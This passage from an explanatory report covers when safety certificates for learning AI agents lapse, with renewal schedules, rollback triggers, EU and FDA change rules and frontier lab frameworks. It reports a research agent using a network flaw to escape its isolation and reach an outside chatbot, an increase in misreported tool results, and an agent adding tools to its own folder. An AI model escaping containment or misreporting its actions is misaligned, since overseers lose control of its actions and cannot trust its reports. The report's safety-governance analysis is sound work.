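Each episode gets a safety cost, which the method divides by the permitted limit and caps at 1. A score of 0 is a perfect episode and a score of 1 is a violation. The engineer describes an acceptable mixture of scores in advance, including the shares of 0s and 1s and the shape of the distribution in between. The method then calculates

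risk under the reference + λ × difference between new runs and reference,

where λ sets how cautious the test is. The difference grows if the new runs contain too many violations, too few perfect episodes or an unusual pattern of scores in between. If the result is within the risk budget, the next update aims for reward. Otherwise the method ignores reward and trains the agent only to reduce its costs.

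Chemingui and colleagues trained simulated robots for 10 million steps. On a task where a robot drives to a goal past hazards, SteinGate kept 98.7% of episodes in the last fifth of training within the cost limit, compared with 25.8% for Constrained Policy Optimization, the method it builds on. Counting only episodes within the limit, SteinGate's reward was about half as high (9.8 against 19.2). A method that models extreme costs directly was just as safe, but its reward was only 3.7.

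SteinGate made its decisions from as few as 8 episodes, and from at most 32 in the tests of sample size. That is enough to steer training but far too few for these certificates, since 32 episodes without a violation only support an upper limit of 9% on the chance of a violation per episode. The paper proves that an update stays within the risk budget with high probability if λ is large enough for the size of the update. But the required λ has the measured difference in its denominator, so it becomes very large when the agent already behaves almost exactly like the reference.

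SafeAdapt checks the agent's actions in listed states without running the agent, whereas SteinGate uses only the cost of each run. If an update sends the robot into an unfamiliar part of the building and the first 32 trips happen to go well, SteinGate will detect nothing unusual.

### A renewal schedule and when to roll back

One workable arrangement is to keep two copies of the agent. One copy learns continuously but acts only in a simulator or a closed test area. The other serves users and changes only at a renewal. New memories and self-written tools stay in a separate store until then, so the serving copy's weights, memory, tools, prompts and connections remain as certified.

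For the warehouse robot, the operator might renew once a week and allow 52 attempts a year, each with an error probability of 5%/52, or about 0.1%. A test of about 16,500 episodes with up to five failures then supports a limit of 0.1%, and all the certificates issued that year are true together with 95% confidence. On 20 simulators, one-minute episodes take about 14 hours. A policy as good as A passes 88% of the time. If a candidate fails, the old version stays in service for another week, and the failed attempt still counts towards the 52. (Any legal duties after a change are a separate matter.)

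If a fresh search for adversaries every week costs too much, the weekly certificate should cover only ordinary use and give the date and version of the last adversarial test.

The operator should decide on the rollback triggers before release, when there is no pressure to explain an alarm away:

- The betting test on crashes reaches its threshold.
- Any part of the serving copy no longer matches the certified version, for example because the agent has written a new tool into its own folder.
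- Novelty alarms become more frequent than their certified rate allows.
- The agent makes an unsafe choice in any of a fixed set of critical situations, which the operator replays every day.
- The share of finished tasks, edits or refusals shifts sharply in either direction, as Composer's editing rate did.

A rollback has to restore the whole agent. If the operator restores last week's weights but leaves this week's memories in place, the customer-service agent from the refund experiment will go on giving refunds, and nobody has tested that combination. The operator needs a complete, working copy of the last certified version and should practise switching to it. If crashes continue after the switch, the cause is probably the building rather than the robot. The old certificate doesn't cover the changed building either, so the robots should stop until someone finds out what changed.

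## Deciding when a change requires a new certificate

Once an operator knows what changed, they must decide whether the old certificate still applies. Regulators and AI developers face the same decision whenever a product changes after approval. In product law, the answer depends largely on which changes the manufacturer described beforehand. The validity of a statistical certificate depends on whether the policy and environment are the same as in the test runs, so a lawful change can still invalidate the failure bound.

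### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the provider needs a conformity assessment, which is a documented check against requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, explains that a later change requires a new assessment if it is what the Act calls a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as a new one. If a customer makes the change, the customer takes on the provider's duties.

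Providers can avoid needing a new certificate by describing changes in advance. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in the initial assessment don't count as substantial, as long as they stay within the limits set there. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write that assessment.

One of the paper's examples is a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the employer also uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, with new data and added video analysis, that is likely to be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether it would be one if the employer retrained the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, or if the vendor swapped the underlying language model for a newer version. That depends partly on which changes were anticipated in the first assessment, but for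 a statistical certificate, both changes create a new policy even if they were anticipated.

A new assessment doesn't have to repeat every test. Under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, manufacturers can keep test results for aspects that the change doesn't affect. This works well for a machine whose brakes and lights are separate, but it is harder to apply to an agent, because changing one decision can alter every later state.

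A change declared in advance can also affect other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's system uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its scores under a declared plan, which makes them more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those in its validation data and may perform worse, although nobody has changed it. Perhaps neither system, taken individually, has undergone a substantial modification. A failure bound for the alarm system would still lapse, because its environment includes the software that supplies the scores.

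*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers new units of an old model. This gives a provider a reason to keep an old design unchanged, even if an update would make it safer.

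The same regulation moved machinery, including the warehouse robot, out of the Act's main regime and into the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. The Commission must add AI requirements to that law that apply by 2 August 2028. CERRE describes the Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification as similar to the Blue Guide's. As a rule of thumb, a change is substantial if it goes beyond the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and calls for new protective measures. Policy B crashes 300 times as often as policy A, so a retraining from A to B that nobody had planned for would probably be substantial.

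### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also approves some changes in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* listing the specific modifications it intends to make. It describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, including the scores the new version must reach. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

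If an update follows the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. The manufacturer has to document the update, and the guidance recommends telling users what has changed. If an update fails a test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The FDA may also require notification if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with such a plan. It guides nurses in moving the probe to take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA's rules for this type of device require the manufacturer to set out the metrics, pass marks and methods for testing future changes, and to say how large a change could significantly affect safety.

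The software's instructions influence where the nurse moves the probe, and so which image the software receives next. Stored scans therefore contain the states that the old version led to. Running a retrained version on those scans would show what it recommends for each image, but not which images would come next if a nurse followed its advice. A sound plan for changes to the guidance itself requires new scans made with the new version.

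A plan of this kind sets in advance the test that the new version has to pass. Passing it can produce a new failure bound, but the old bound doesn't carry over. If the warehouse operator's plan allows ten updates and splits a 5% error probability equally among them, each update needs 5,296 clean episodes for a 0.1% limit, instead of 2,995.

### What frontier AI developers commit to

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. New laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold the companies to account, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that many of the frameworks share, including a timetable for evaluations during training and before and after deployment.

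Some early frameworks set numerical triggers for new evaluations. Google DeepMind's first version, from May 2024, aimed to evaluate after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Both companies have since revised their frameworks. These triggers are easy to check, but a rule based on compute misses changes like the saved notes that made a coding agent less likely to refuse harmful requests.

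OpenAI's main trigger is capability. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. In September 2026, after further evaluations, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level (*Path to Astra*). Capability thresholds suit dangers that grow with skill, such as hacking. They would not distinguish policy B from policy A, because B has no capability that A lacks and only chooses the narrow corridor more often.

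OpenAI's newer rules take more account of how people use a model. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the evidence for a risk assessment includes monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents.

### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review evaluates the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. The table is based on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

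| Stage | Where the model acts | Tests before the stage begins | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems without internet access | Not specified in the report | Containment and monitoring |
| Staff use | Internet, Slack, company code and infrastructure | Alignment, ease of monitoring, replays of internal coding tasks | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Customers' tasks and systems | Further safety tests and automated attacks, plus outside testing for the most capable models | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

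Moving a model can change its environment even when its weights stay the same. Good behavior in isolation doesn't show how a model will behave with access to Slack. OpenAI saw the effect of such a move when it gave some staff a model trained for long tasks and they ran into failures that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and began to monitor whole runs (OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)).

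A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation for any frontier reinforcement-learning run to continue. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

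To maintain a safety case, its owner needs to know which facts each claim depends on. A claim that assumes the model has no internet access fails as soon as the model finds a way out, even if nobody has updated the model. This happened on 20 September 2026, when a research agent used a flaw in the training network's name-lookup service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent blocks.

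The company can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Withdrawing a certificate protects nobody until the agent stops, so an operator should also measure how long stopping it takes.

### Whether small updates should count as covered

Full renewal takes time, and a faulty version may stay in use while the tests run. Waymo needed 12 days to update its fleet after the school-bus violations, and a long test beforehand would have kept the old software on the road longer. Evidence also suggests that risk often changes little between versions. In OpenAI's forecasting study, the typical rate of misbehaviour changed only about 1.5-fold from the previous model to GPT-5.4. Under the Blue Guide, software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

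Supporters of full renewal can cite the same study, in which the rate of misreported tool results roughly tripled. They can also cite Waymo, whose violations began with a change to something other than how its cars handle school buses.

Both sides could agree that most small updates are harmless, but they disagree about whether anyone can tell in advance which ones are. The number of edited lines, the hours of training and the average change in the agent's choices are easy to measure, but none of them limits how much those choices change in a rare state. Rare states can account for much of the risk, as the narrow corridor does for policy A.

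The case for full renewal is therefore stronger unless the operator has a limit that holds in every relevant state, such as an enforced ratio cap, a certified region of weights or a shield. If a good simulator can run 3,000 episodes overnight, there is little reason to argue about whether an update is small. When a repair is urgent, however, the operator may have to choose between a version with a known fault and a repaired version without a certificate, and the repaired version can be the better choice. The operator should then release it with extra restrictions, such as a lower speed or a human supervisor, and tell customers that its certificate is pending.

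### A scope statement for the corridor robot

For policy A, a completed statement might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Policy A, release 4.2, including weights, control software, prompts and settings, with an empty memory |
| Starting conditions | The four loading bays, in their usual proportions, with a load of up to 50 kg |
| Environment | North warehouse, floor plan of 1 October 2026, both corridors open, people crossing in 10% of episodes, wet floor in 5% |
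| Dates | Test runs 2–4 November 2026, valid from 9 November 2026 |
| Failure event | Contact with a person, vehicle, rack or wall during an episode of at most 20 decisions |
| Evidence | 3,000 independent episodes without a failure |
| Failure bound (ε) | 0.1% of episodes |
| Error probability (δ) | 5%, for this certificate alone |
| Coverage gaps | Narrow corridor (one trip) and ramps (none) |
| Excluded adversaries | Anyone who blocks a corridor on purpose, deliberately steps in the robot's way, or tampers with its sensors or software |
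| Permitted changes | Changes to logs and displays that the policy never reads, and new versions that never give an action more than 1.01 times policy A's probability, at a limit of 0.12% |
| Expiry | 9 February 2027, or earlier if an entry stops being true or the crash monitor raises an alarm |

A buyer should convert ε into an expected number of crashes before accepting it. At 200 episodes a day, an ε of 0.1% allows one crash every five days on average. The failure event doesn't include unfinished deliveries, so the buyer needs a separate figure for those.

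The certificate has an expiry date so that the operator has to check whether anything has changed. The evidence from 3,000 runs doesn't weaken with age if the robot and the building stay the same, but over a few months somebody is likely to move a rack without telling the person responsible for the certificate. There is no formula for choosing the date.

### Five changes to the robot

If retraining the robot produces policy B, the certificate lapses. B takes the narrow corridor 600 times as often as A, far above the cap of 1.01 times. Transferring A's certificate to B would give a limit of 60%, which is too high to be useful. A retrained policy that respects the cap at every decision keeps a certificate, with the limit raised to 0.12%. The operator has to enforce the cap in software, because checking it only in the recorded states would miss violations in other states.

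Suppose the robot instead starts saving notes about its routes. If only engineers read them, the policy receives the same inputs as before and the certificate still applies. It stops applying once the policy can read the notes, even if they are harmless, because every test run used an empty memory. Deleting the notes restores policy A, and the certificate applies again if nothing else has changed and it hasn't expired.

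Adding a tool that opens the fire door gives the agent an action that policy A could never take. The policy ratio for that action is infinite, which exceeds any cap, and the old runs contain no evidence about what happens once the door is open, so the certificate lapses. Blocking every call to the tool may not preserve the certificate, because language models usually learn about their tools from a description in the prompt, and the added text can influence their other choices. A shield's certificate, however, would still hold if the shield blocks the new call.

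Of the changes considered here, only new users can sometimes be handled with a simple recalculation. Temporary staff arrive before Christmas, and people now cross the robot's path in 40% of episodes instead of 10%. Episodes with a crossing are four times as common and the others are rarer, so the crash rate can be at most four times the old one. The certificate transfers with a limit of 0.4%, at the same confidence. This assumes that both percentages are right and that the new staff walk through the warehouse much as the old staff did. If they jump in front of the robot to see whether it stops, the certificate lapses. An agent open to the public will probably have some users who test it like this from the start.

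The certificate also lapses when the robot moves to a new site, even if its policy stays the same, because the floor, traffic and layout all affect the outcome of each action and the operator has no runs there. The move may not legally count as a modification, since neither the machine nor its purpose has changed. The simplest remedy is to run 2,995 clean episodes in the new building. An operator who expects to move robots often could test at many sites instead. One clean episode in each of 59 warehouses, picked at random from a large chain, supports a limit of 5% on the chance of a crash in a single episode at another randomly picked warehouse in that chain. Another 3,000 runs in the first building would not lower that limit.
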